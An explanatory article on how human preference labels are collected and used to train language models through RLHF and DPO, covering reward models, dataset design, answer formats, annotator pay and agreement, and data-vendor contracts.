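# Human preference labels as training data for language models: what they capture and what they miss

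## How a reader's choice becomes a training signal

A preference label is a record that a person judged one response to a prompt better than another. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in large numbers and use them to fine-tune language models, which write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. The usual method, which became widely known with ChatGPT, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a second model to predict the human choices, then adjust the language model to write responses that the second model predicts people will prefer.

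In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) print a Reddit post by a man of twenty who has his first ever date tomorrow. He will pick the girl up and they will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and would like tips. The task is to summarise his post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). One candidate summary says he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. The other mentions that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. An annotator, the person who gives the label, reads the post and both summaries and picks one. The label records which summary she picked, but not why. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind.

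### From a pretrained model to a policy

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of answering. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, illustrates this with the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name and then continued with fragments about an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

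Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developers continue the same next-token training on those examples so that the model learns to imitate them. The model's answers then have roughly the right form, but Stiennon and colleagues describe limits to this method. It penalises every departure from the human text, without distinguishing an invented fact from a different choice of synonym. It also pulls the model towards all of the demonstrations, including the sloppy ones.

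To collect preference labels, the developers have the fine-tuned model write several responses to each prompt and ask annotators which is best. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each pair can serve as a label.

People cannot judge everything that a model writes during training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used two million responses per training run, but 5,000 human comparisons for its simplest tasks. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict which responses people would prefer. They typically take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it until the response that the annotator chose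 tends to get the higher number. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the predicted chance that a person would prefer one to the other. The finished reward model can then score summaries of posts that no annotator has seen.

The last stage changes the language model itself. In this setting it goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution over the responses it might give to a prompt. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The early papers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The objective fits on one line:

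maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response written by the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E is the average over many prompts and responses. π₀ is the model from which training started, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how heavily to penalize moving away. If the policy has made a response twenty times as probable as it was under π₀, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points of reward.

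Without this penalty, training would push the policy towards whatever texts the reward model scores highest, including texts unlike any the annotators compared, for which the scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly for this reason and partly to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it even more in their style experiments. Annotators in those experiments judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

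The objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose two summaries were equally probable at the start and their scores differ by one point. The higher-scoring summary becomes about 2.7 times as probable as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as probable if β is 0.1. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it shifts probabilities in the same direction, and a weak penalty (a small β) can make the model nearly certain to favor one response over another whose score is only modestly lower.

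*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the scores determine the best policy to work backwards from a policy to the scores. A response's score is β times the logarithm of the same probability ratio, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train the policy directly on the labels, raising the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

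Commercial developers have since combined preference labels with other signals, including automatic checks on mathematics and code. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the same order of stages for ChatGPT, from pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The last stage, however, uses several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them.

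### Why developers ask for comparisons

Preference labels are needed because no one has a formula for good text. Summarisation researchers had a candidate in ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between a summary and a human-written reference. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with their annotators' choices. On pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, the summary the annotators chose had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. On pairs from a model trained on preference labels, the figure was about 50%, or chance level.

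Much of what people ask a chatbot has no reference text to compare an answer with. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and shows the answers of two commercial models. One poem rhymes neatly and describes a fish with a hopeful view of her bowl. The other is looser and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, but a reader can usually say which she prefers.

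The argument for collecting people's choices, instead of paying them to write more and better poems, goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the approach on Atari games and simulated robots before anyone applied it to large language models. They wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. Steering the many joints of a simulated robot through a backflip by hand is hard, but about an hour of choosing between clips one or two seconds long was enough to train one. Lambert makes a similar claim about text, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

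That seems right for most everyday prompts, but it is more an intuition than a measured result. The early language experiments did not settle whether an hour spent comparing responses improves a model more than an hour spent writing them. To find out, Stiennon and colleagues would have needed an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, which they did not collect because of the cost.

Another option is to have annotators grade each response on its own, say from 1 to 5. A grade in principle holds more information, since it measures how good a response is rather than only which of two is better, but people use scales differently. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when giving an absolute number. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as grades for training. Christiano and colleagues likewise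 found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and just as informative.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a more recent study outside chatbots, annotators judged aesthetic quality both by scoring items one at a time and by comparing them. With scoring, the average ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme scores (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. The correlation between one annotator's ranking and the group's was between 0.71 and 0.87 with scores and between 0.78 and 0.92 with comparisons. Those ranges overlap, so the gain in agreement is moderate. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) similarly found that comparisons of image captions were faster and more consistent between raters. The exact numbers should not be applied to long chatbot answers, which take more reading and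 can differ in many more ways at once.

Because the label is relative, the chosen response may still be wrong. As Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, it is only the better of those on the screen. Suppose a user asks why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and both responses explain that its great length makes it stand out. The annotator picks the clearer explanation, and the pair goes into the dataset in the same form as a pair whose winner was true. A model can still learn something useful from it, perhaps about clarity, and in other pairs the winner may at least be the less incorrect of two bad answers. But the label can't record that both responses should have rejected the question. Ouyang and colleagues report this weakness in their trained model, which sometimes failed to notice that an instruction rested on a false premise.

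### What the early experiments gained

Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models between 2019 and 2022. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Their summarisation models, trained on 60,000 labels, mostly copied sentences from the source.

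Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation with larger models and closer supervision of the labelling. Their yardstick was the summary that each Reddit user had written for his or her own post. Judges preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preference labels to the user's own summary 61% of the time. A model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, managed 43%. Some of the improvement came from length, because the models trained on labels also wrote more. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. After a correction for it, judges still preferred the larger label-trained model to the human summaries about 65% of the time. (The beach summary with the cycling and the nerves is that model's work, and the plainer one comes from its imitation-trained counterpart.)

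Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to general instructions, using prompts mainly from customers of OpenAI's API, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Some of this improvement came from the demonstrations, since GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning. A better test of the labels is to compare InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Annotators preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time.

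All of these figures are preferences, mostly from the same pool of people whose labels trained the models. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that this kind of evaluation is perilous, because it shows that a policy fits its annotators' judgements but not whether those judgements capture what matters. The InstructGPT experiments partly address this concern. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where a response should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Annotators checked for this specific fault, which is a stricter test than choosing a favourite. So models do learn something real from the labels, at least about the preferences of a specific group, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as mostly their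 annotators and researchers.

It is harder to say what else the labels teach, because they don't record the reason for a choice. The annotator who chose the second beach summary may have liked the detail about cycling, the mention of nerves, the friendly thanks at the end, or simply the greater length, and the label would be the same. Fitting a reward model means inferring from thousands of such choices what led to them, then expressing helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste as one number. A policy can therefore learn from its annotators only the aspects of quality that can be inferred from their choices.

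## Collecting the comparisons

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two or more responses and a label, and developers obtain these in different ways. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of probabilities:

Pr(x, y₁, y₂, ℓ) = Pr(x) · Pr(y₁, y₂ | x) · Pr(ℓ | x, y₁, y₂)

As before, x is a prompt, each y is a response to it, and ℓ is the label. The factors describe which prompts enter the dataset, which responses annotators see for each prompt, and how annotators choose. If developers change the mix of prompts or draw the responses from another model, the reward model can change even if the annotators' tastes stay the same.

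### Where the prompts come from

OpenAI had few suitable prompts when it started on InstructGPT, because customers of plain GPT-3 seldom wrote instructions to it. Annotators therefore wrote the first prompts, which included arbitrary tasks, tasks with worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had described when they applied for access. Once an early InstructGPT was running, customers became the main source. The reward model's training set had 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 from annotators. About 46% of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story, 12% were open questions and 4% asked for a summary. More than 96% of the data was in English. A reward model trained on this mix is therefore trained on far more comparisons of English stories than of, say, Portuguese summaries.

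InstructGPT's annotators judged responses to prompts that customers had written. They had to guess what each customer wanted, and could skip a prompt when the task was very unclear. In two academic datasets, people judged responses to prompts they had written themselves. One of these, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models. Each participant was asked to hold two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The type of conversation clearly affected the topics people raised.

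*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the other dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators wrote some of the opening prompts, and the researchers set the rest so that many people would judge the same responses. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt has only one annotator. If one PRISM participant liked a blunt answer about immigration and another liked a cautious one, we can't tell from the data whether they disagree or merely asked different questions.

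People who label responses to their own prompts may favor the ones that agree with opinions they put in the prompt. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether the same person should do both jobs. But splitting the jobs makes longer conversations impractical, since the person who writes the next message has to see an answer first.

For some prompts, annotators have little reason to prefer one response over the other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives generic greetings and routine factual answers as examples. An annotator shown two acceptable greetings must still submit a label, and that label looks like any other in the dataset.

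### Responses have to differ

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot that he is struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a reply about how healing takes time. If the model writes only secular replies, annotators can still pick the better of two, but no one can tell from their labels whether they wanted a religious one. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preference" for a feature that differs between the compared responses, and "expressed preference" for one that also predicts which response annotators chose. Annotators can therefore express a preference in a dataset only if the responses they compare differ on that feature.

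Developers usually get different responses by sampling several times from the same model, or from several models, at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model pick less probable next tokens more often. Zhang and colleagues tested how much variety this produces on matters where people are known to differ, using two dimensions of values from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. One runs from religious and traditional values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing individual autonomy ("self-expression").

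The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had curated three of the responses, one balanced and one for each end of a value dimension, and the fourth was the ordinary output of a Llama model. In every country, people's preferences varied widely along both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly everything the models wrote fell on the secular and self-expression side, and only 41% of people's preference scores lay within the range that the models covered. Four samples from a single model included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. Raising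 the temperature did not reliably help, because it varies the wording, and a model can express the same values in many different words.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by simply asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of response in the set makes another of the same kind less likely.

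They also tested whether the wider choice helps a model learn. They prepared different sets of candidate responses to PRISM's prompts, then had GPT-4o choose the response in each pair that better fitted a given value, such as traditional values. Models fine-tuned on ordinarily sampled candidates, whether from one model or from 21, beat their untrained versions about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately diverse candidates won around 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and graded the results, this is good evidence that the candidates can limit what training achieves even when the labeller applies a clear criterion consistently. It does not show how much a model would learn from the less consistent choices of human annotators.

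PRISM and Community Alignment sampled the responses that people compared in different ways. In PRISM, up to four of the 21 models answered a participant's opening message. The participant scored the answers, and the highest-scoring model supplied two sampled responses at each later turn. In Community Alignment's opening turns, a single model was instructed to write three diverse responses, and the fourth was an ordinary Llama response.

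To find out how the responses within each dataset differ, Movva and colleagues converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. It had 32 features for each dataset and could use an average of four per pair. A language model described each feature in words, based on pairs in which that feature was strong. The researchers kept only the descriptions that were also accurate for pairs the model had not been given.

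PRISM's features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with the prompt at all. Refusing to give personal opinions on controversial topics appears in 20% of the data, and asserting definite opinions in 23%. Community Alignment's responses are fairly constant in style but vary in content. They differ in whether they recommend practical steps or a change of mindset (15%), suggest lesser-known places (13%), and stress sustainability (13%). People who started values conversations received the same instruction in both datasets. A developer can learn from PRISM whether people want a chatbot to discuss abortion, but probably not much about whether they like budget or luxury travel tips.

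Movva and colleagues think the sampling methods explain the contrast. That seems likely, though nobody varied the sampling while holding everything else fixed. PRISM also instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway people, and short answers have less room to differ in substance. Movva and colleagues' method relies on embeddings, which are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so they left out mathematics, coding and other questions with a right answer. The method's practical advantage is that it needs no labels, so a developer can check what a set of response pairs could measure before paying anyone to judge them.

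Developers can also build pairs around a feature they care about. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about a goldfish, first with every sentence starting with the letter g and then without that condition. The poem that follows the rule becomes the chosen response and the other the rejected one, with no annotator involved. But the two poems differ in more than their initial letters, and Lambert thought the unconstrained one was also worse.

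### Why developers want on-policy data

Lambert says developers generally assume that the best labels are on-policy, meaning that people labeled responses from the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly refers to data from the latest version of the policy, but for preference labels it also covers responses from a closely related model.

A reward model is unreliable on texts unlike those the annotators compared, and the language model keeps producing such texts as it trains. For example, an early model might often repeat itself until training on the labels removes the repetition. The improved model's responses then differ in other ways, perhaps in whether they back up a confident claim, and the reward model has seen few comparisons decided by that difference. Annotators can supply those comparisons by labeling the improved model's own output. Some of the comparisons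 for InstructGPT used responses from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, though most used responses from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

The alternative is to reuse labelled responses from other models, often stronger ones. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of the methods, describes the drawback as training the policy on responses it is unlikely to write. Some methods weight each example by how likely the current policy is to write it, relative to the model that did, to try to correct for this. In the simplest version, a response gets a tenth of the weight if the policy is a tenth as likely to write it as the source model was. On-policy data avoids the mismatch but costs more, because the model has to generate new responses throughout the project. It can also make training unstable if many of those responses are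 poor.

Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. He cites research that favours on-policy data over popular datasets pooled from many models, and notes that the published accounts of Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of collection and training. These repeated rounds are weak evidence that on-policy labels matter, because a company that simply kept buying data while improving its product would also go through them.

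On-policy sampling also makes it harder to collect varied responses, because responses from a single model tend to resemble each other. Kirk and colleagues saw this in PRISM. After the opening turn, when both responses came from the same model, they were more alike in style and content, and participants gave them closer scores. Lambert prints two responses that ChatGPT once asked him to choose between, and their content is nearly identical. Developers need labels on typical responses to get accurate scores for what a model currently writes, but they have to show annotators atypical ones to teach it something it rarely does. Community Alignment's opening sets contain some of each.

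### What the annotator can answer

The form of the question put to annotators determines how much of their judgement the data captures. Developers have used many forms, but most reward models are trained on the answers as binary labels, which record only which of two responses the annotator preferred.

| Form of answer | What it records | What a binary label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Which one the annotator prefers | Nothing, but indifference was never recorded |
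| Five-point comparison with a tie | Direction, slight or strong preference, or a tie | The strength, and usually every tied pair |
| Eight-point comparison without a tie | Direction, and strength in four steps | The strength, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear win |
| Separate score for each response | How good each one is on the annotator's own scale | Whether both were good or both bad, and the size of the gap |
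| Choice of the best of four | The winner | Nothing, but the order of the other three was never recorded |
| Ranking of several responses | Their complete order | Little, if developers keep all the pairs |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one response | There is no pair to label unless another response to the prompt has a vote |
| Written reason | The annotator's own account of the choice | The whole account |

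Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting preference data. A typical five-point comparison scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic used eight points in its early work, which left no middle option, so annotators had to favor one response. It then reduced their answers to a binary signal for its reward model, so a slight preference had the same effect on training as a strong one.

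Offering annotators a tie option has drawbacks, and so does leaving it out. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) let annotators call two responses equal, and annotators chose this in 31% of comparisons. The usual training objective needs a winner, so developers who follow the standard recipe drop those pairs, as Bansal, Dang and Grover do, and lose nearly a third of the annotators' work. Without the tie option, those pairs would have stayed in the data, but the winners might have been chosen at random. A reward model could learn from ties if the objective pushed the two responses' scores together.

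Scoring each response separately preserves more information than ranking them. PRISM's participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored its position as a number from 1 to 100, hidden from participants to keep them from anchoring on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues chose this form partly because scores can be converted into a ranking but not recovered from one. They acknowledge that the slider demands more thought and adds noise, on top of the usual differences in how people use a scale. Developers who train on comparisons still convert such scores into pairs. One common method, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, takes the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the chosen one and pairs it with a randomly picked lower-scoring response. In the resulting data, a pair scored 90 and 88 can look the same as a pair scored 90 and 10.

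Choosing the best of several responses is quicker than ranking them but records less. With four responses, choosing the best yields three pairs, each including the winner, while a full ranking yields six. InstructGPT's developers found that pairs from the same ranking overlap too much to be treated as independent examples. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, meaning it had begun to fit those examples at the expense of new ones. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt in a single step.

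Many products have a thumbs-up button because pressing it takes almost no effort. A thumbs-up rates one response without comparing it to another, but Lambert notes that some training algorithms, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, can use one-sided signals like this directly. The users who press the button are presumably those who feel strongly about the response.

Written reasons come closest to recording why someone chose a response. Community Alignment includes them for 44% of its comparisons. One annotator, for example, praised a response for its measured advice and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. PRISM collected comments on the conversation as a whole, and these averaged 29 words. To check whether such reasons match the text, Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of Community Alignment's explanations with the four features that their method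 had found active in each pair. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of these features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so people's reasons have some connection with the differences between the responses. But Movva and colleagues also point out that people are often poor at describing what influenced them, and that many of the explanations are short.

None of these forms records whether the annotator read both responses to the end. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) collects evidence of this. While participants rate or compare answers from four commercial and open models, software records about ten times a second which character they are looking at and where the mouse is. Participants must send at least three messages and spend at least 90 seconds on the task. These records could help distinguish considered preferences from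 those based on a quick glance at the opening lines, but collecting them requires tracking people's eyes as they work.

### When ratings contradict rankings

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the form of the question affects which response wins, as well as the amount of detail collected. If it affected only the detail, developers could choose the cheapest form. The researchers took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Half of the workers scored each response on its own from 1 to 7. The other half saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three of them. They converted the scores into preferences, so a response scored 5 beat one scored 4.

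The two methods gave the same result for 40.6% of the pairs, not far above the 33% or so expected by chance, given how often each method produced each result. Most of the disagreements were mild. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while in 14% the methods gave different winners. When both methods gave a winner, they agreed about two times in three.

Part of the conflict surely comes from the people rather than the question, because different workers gave the ratings and the rankings, and even workers who answered the same question often disagreed. The rating scale also produces ties easily. Around 80% of the responses scored above 4, and workers gave the top score freely, so two decent answers often got the same score. A follow-up test suggests that seeing two responses together also changes how people score them. Bansal and colleagues used the same 1–7 scale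 to collect scores for responses shown side by side, and these conflicted with the scores given in isolation on 58% of 500 pairs.

Annotators' comments suggest that people attend to different things when they compare two responses than when they score each one alone. For one prompt, the annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who scored each response alone gave the dull one a middling score and marked the dense one down heavily for being dense and for not following the instructions. People comparing a pair may focus on how the responses differ, while people scoring a single response can judge it only against the task. That would explain this example, but a handful of comments cannot establish how common the effect is.

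The format of an evaluation can also decide which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, using labels from GPT-3.5 because human labels would have cost too much. They then had Alpaca write 64 responses to each new prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. People compared the results with responses from an older OpenAI model. Plain Alpaca won 33.9% of these comparisons. It won 39.2% with the ratings-based reward model and 45.1% with the rankings-based one. When people scored each response separately, the ratings-based version did very slightly better, gaining about 5 points over plain Alpaca, while the rankings-based version gained about 4. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement that users will notice, since users normally see one answer at a time.

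More recent tests of format and presentation often use models as judges, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) does. The order of the responses affects these models' judgments. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the response that people preferred came first, and 69.3% when it came second. Song reports work in which models favoured the first response, so the direction of the bias varies. Bansal and colleagues dealt with it by asking GPT-3.5 about each pair in both orders and recording a tie when its answer flipped. The sizes of these effects should not be assumed to hold for people, but a developer can also guard against order bias in human annotators by varying which response appears on which side.

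Other details of the screen have been studied less. Lambert thinks that users may judge a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, to be less intelligent if it replies too fast. PRISM showed only finished responses, so people couldn't watch one appear faster than another, but it also left out of the comparison any response that took more than 30 seconds.

### The people who choose

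For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, and wrote answers to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the flags and rankings, and an average score of about 6 out of 7 on the written answers. It also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The test very likely selected careful people, as intended, but it also selected people who already tended to agree with OpenAI's researchers, so the labels are not an independent sample of opinion. Of the 19 annotators who answered a later survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

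OpenAI gave the contractors written instructions that responses should be helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response would answer the question the user meant to ask, in clear language and without rambling. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful response would reject the premise. When these aims conflicted, annotators were to put helpfulness to the user first while labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations. In those evaluations, a slightly less truthful or harmless response could still be preferred if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

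A conscientious annotator comparing a neat solution that contains a made-up detail with a clumsier but accurate one could choose the first during training and the second during evaluation without changing her opinion. Her label would partly record OpenAI's policy at the time. InstructGPT's annotators also ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts and harmful advice, and scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

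Kirk and colleagues took the opposite approach with PRISM. To find out how people differ, they gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. They recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That comes to about £10.50 a person, or roughly 23 pence for each of the 68,371 responses participants scored, before any fees to the site. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Bansal and colleagues paid their Mechanical Turk workers $18 an hour. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited through a data-labelling platform, earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their education and country. They went through a training phase and attention tests, and staff audited their written explanations. The median annotator made 67 comparisons,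 against 19 in PRISM. Having more comparisons from each person allows researchers to study individual tastes, but it also gives each person more time to fall into habits.

Much less is public about the people who label comparisons for commercial models. Lambert describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he writes, no developer of an open model has released both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He says that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and asks how their workplace context shapes it. Pay and time limits plausibly matter a good deal. An annotator who earns a fixed amount per comparison has a reason to skim two long answers and choose the one that looks better organised, while someone on an hourly rate doesn't lose pay by checking a claim. InstructGPT's survey gives only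 limited evidence of how annotators felt about the work. Respondents generally enjoyed the task and thought the pay fair, though some found it repetitive.

Unpaid users supply labels too. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors send a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Unlike InstructGPT's annotators, they aren't screened or given long instructions. They ask whatever they like, including things a hired annotator might never write. Movva and colleagues found refusals of the user's request in 16% of the Arena data. OpenAI has also asked ChatGPT users which of two responses they prefer. People who ask about their own problem are well placed to tell whether an answer helps them, but they choose whether to vote, and nobody asks them to look up facts first.

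A more recent worry is that annotators use AI themselves. An annotator could paste both responses into a chatbot and report its verdict as her own. The developer would then be paying for human judgement but receiving AI feedback, and data labelled as human would reflect the chatbot's tendencies. PRISM discouraged participants from submitting text written by a language model. An auditor can at least inspect written explanations for signs of AI use, whereas a click on A or B looks the same whether a person or a chatbot made the choice.

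### A six-week contract

Lambert describes how a company buys preference labels, using the example of a six-week contract for about $500,000, which he considers small. At Community Alignment's rates, that sum would pay for between 5,600 and 18,000 hours of annotators' time if none of it went to the vendor.

Data vendors have more customers than they can serve, and they favour those with big budgets and well-known names, so a new company may have to wait. They often discount the early batches to win repeat business. Lambert says vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms can also prohibit the buyer from releasing the data or models openly, so a developer that hopes to publish its dataset needs to check them before signing.

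Next, the developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions that set out priorities and cover difficult cases, much as InstructGPT's did. The vendor also reserves its annotators' time. People who can judge mathematics or code are in such demand that the developer must book them weeks ahead. If the developer realises halfway through that it would be better to wait for an improved model, it may not be able to postpone the work, because the vendor has already scheduled its annotators.

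Labels then arrive in weekly batches. In the early weeks, the developer reads the labels, finds where annotators have misunderstood the instructions, and sends corrections. It expects to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. It also has to train on new labels as they arrive to find out whether they help, so a team without a working training pipeline cannot give the vendor useful feedback in time.

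By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be making the model visibly better. The preference for on-policy data makes this timing matter, because annotators compare responses from a model that the developer is running for them, and ideally that model improves as training proceeds. Lambert describes inexperienced teams whose evaluation scores barely improve while the contract continues, so they spend the last weeks collecting labels on responses from a model they have little confidence in. If they later switch to a different model, those labels will be partly out of date.

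Larger developers repeat the cycle. Lambert says data collection for Llama 2 went through 14 stages. He expects developers have spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a final model, and regards this as a normal cost of the work. Many teams that cannot afford this skip human labels and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

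## Disagreement between annotators and within one

To check a batch of labels, a developer can give the same pairs to two people and count how often they choose the same response. In OpenAI's early experiments, the two agreed about three times in four. Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 73% agreement among the annotators who supplied the training data and 77% among a second group who had not. Agreement was lower in Anthropic's first large collection of chatbot comparisons, where Yuntao Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time.

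Training the annotators better would not have removed all of this disagreement. OpenAI's researchers set the summarisation task themselves and still disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of the pairs.

### What the agreement figures measure

Raw percentages overstate agreement, because two people who choose at random between two responses will match half the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

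κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks each option. If both pick the left-hand response half the time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Raw agreement of 73% then gives κ = (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to complete agreement.

Preference labels are usually close to balanced like this, since the better response is about as likely to be on the left as on the right. When one answer dominates, high raw agreement means much less. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four language models to grade whether retrieved documents supported the claims in legal answers. Pairs of models gave the same grade 84.3% of the time on average. But 86% of the answers got the top grade, and graders who gave it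 that often at random would agree about three-quarters of the time. The formula then gives a κ below 0.4, lower than that of the human annotators, who agreed 73% of the time.

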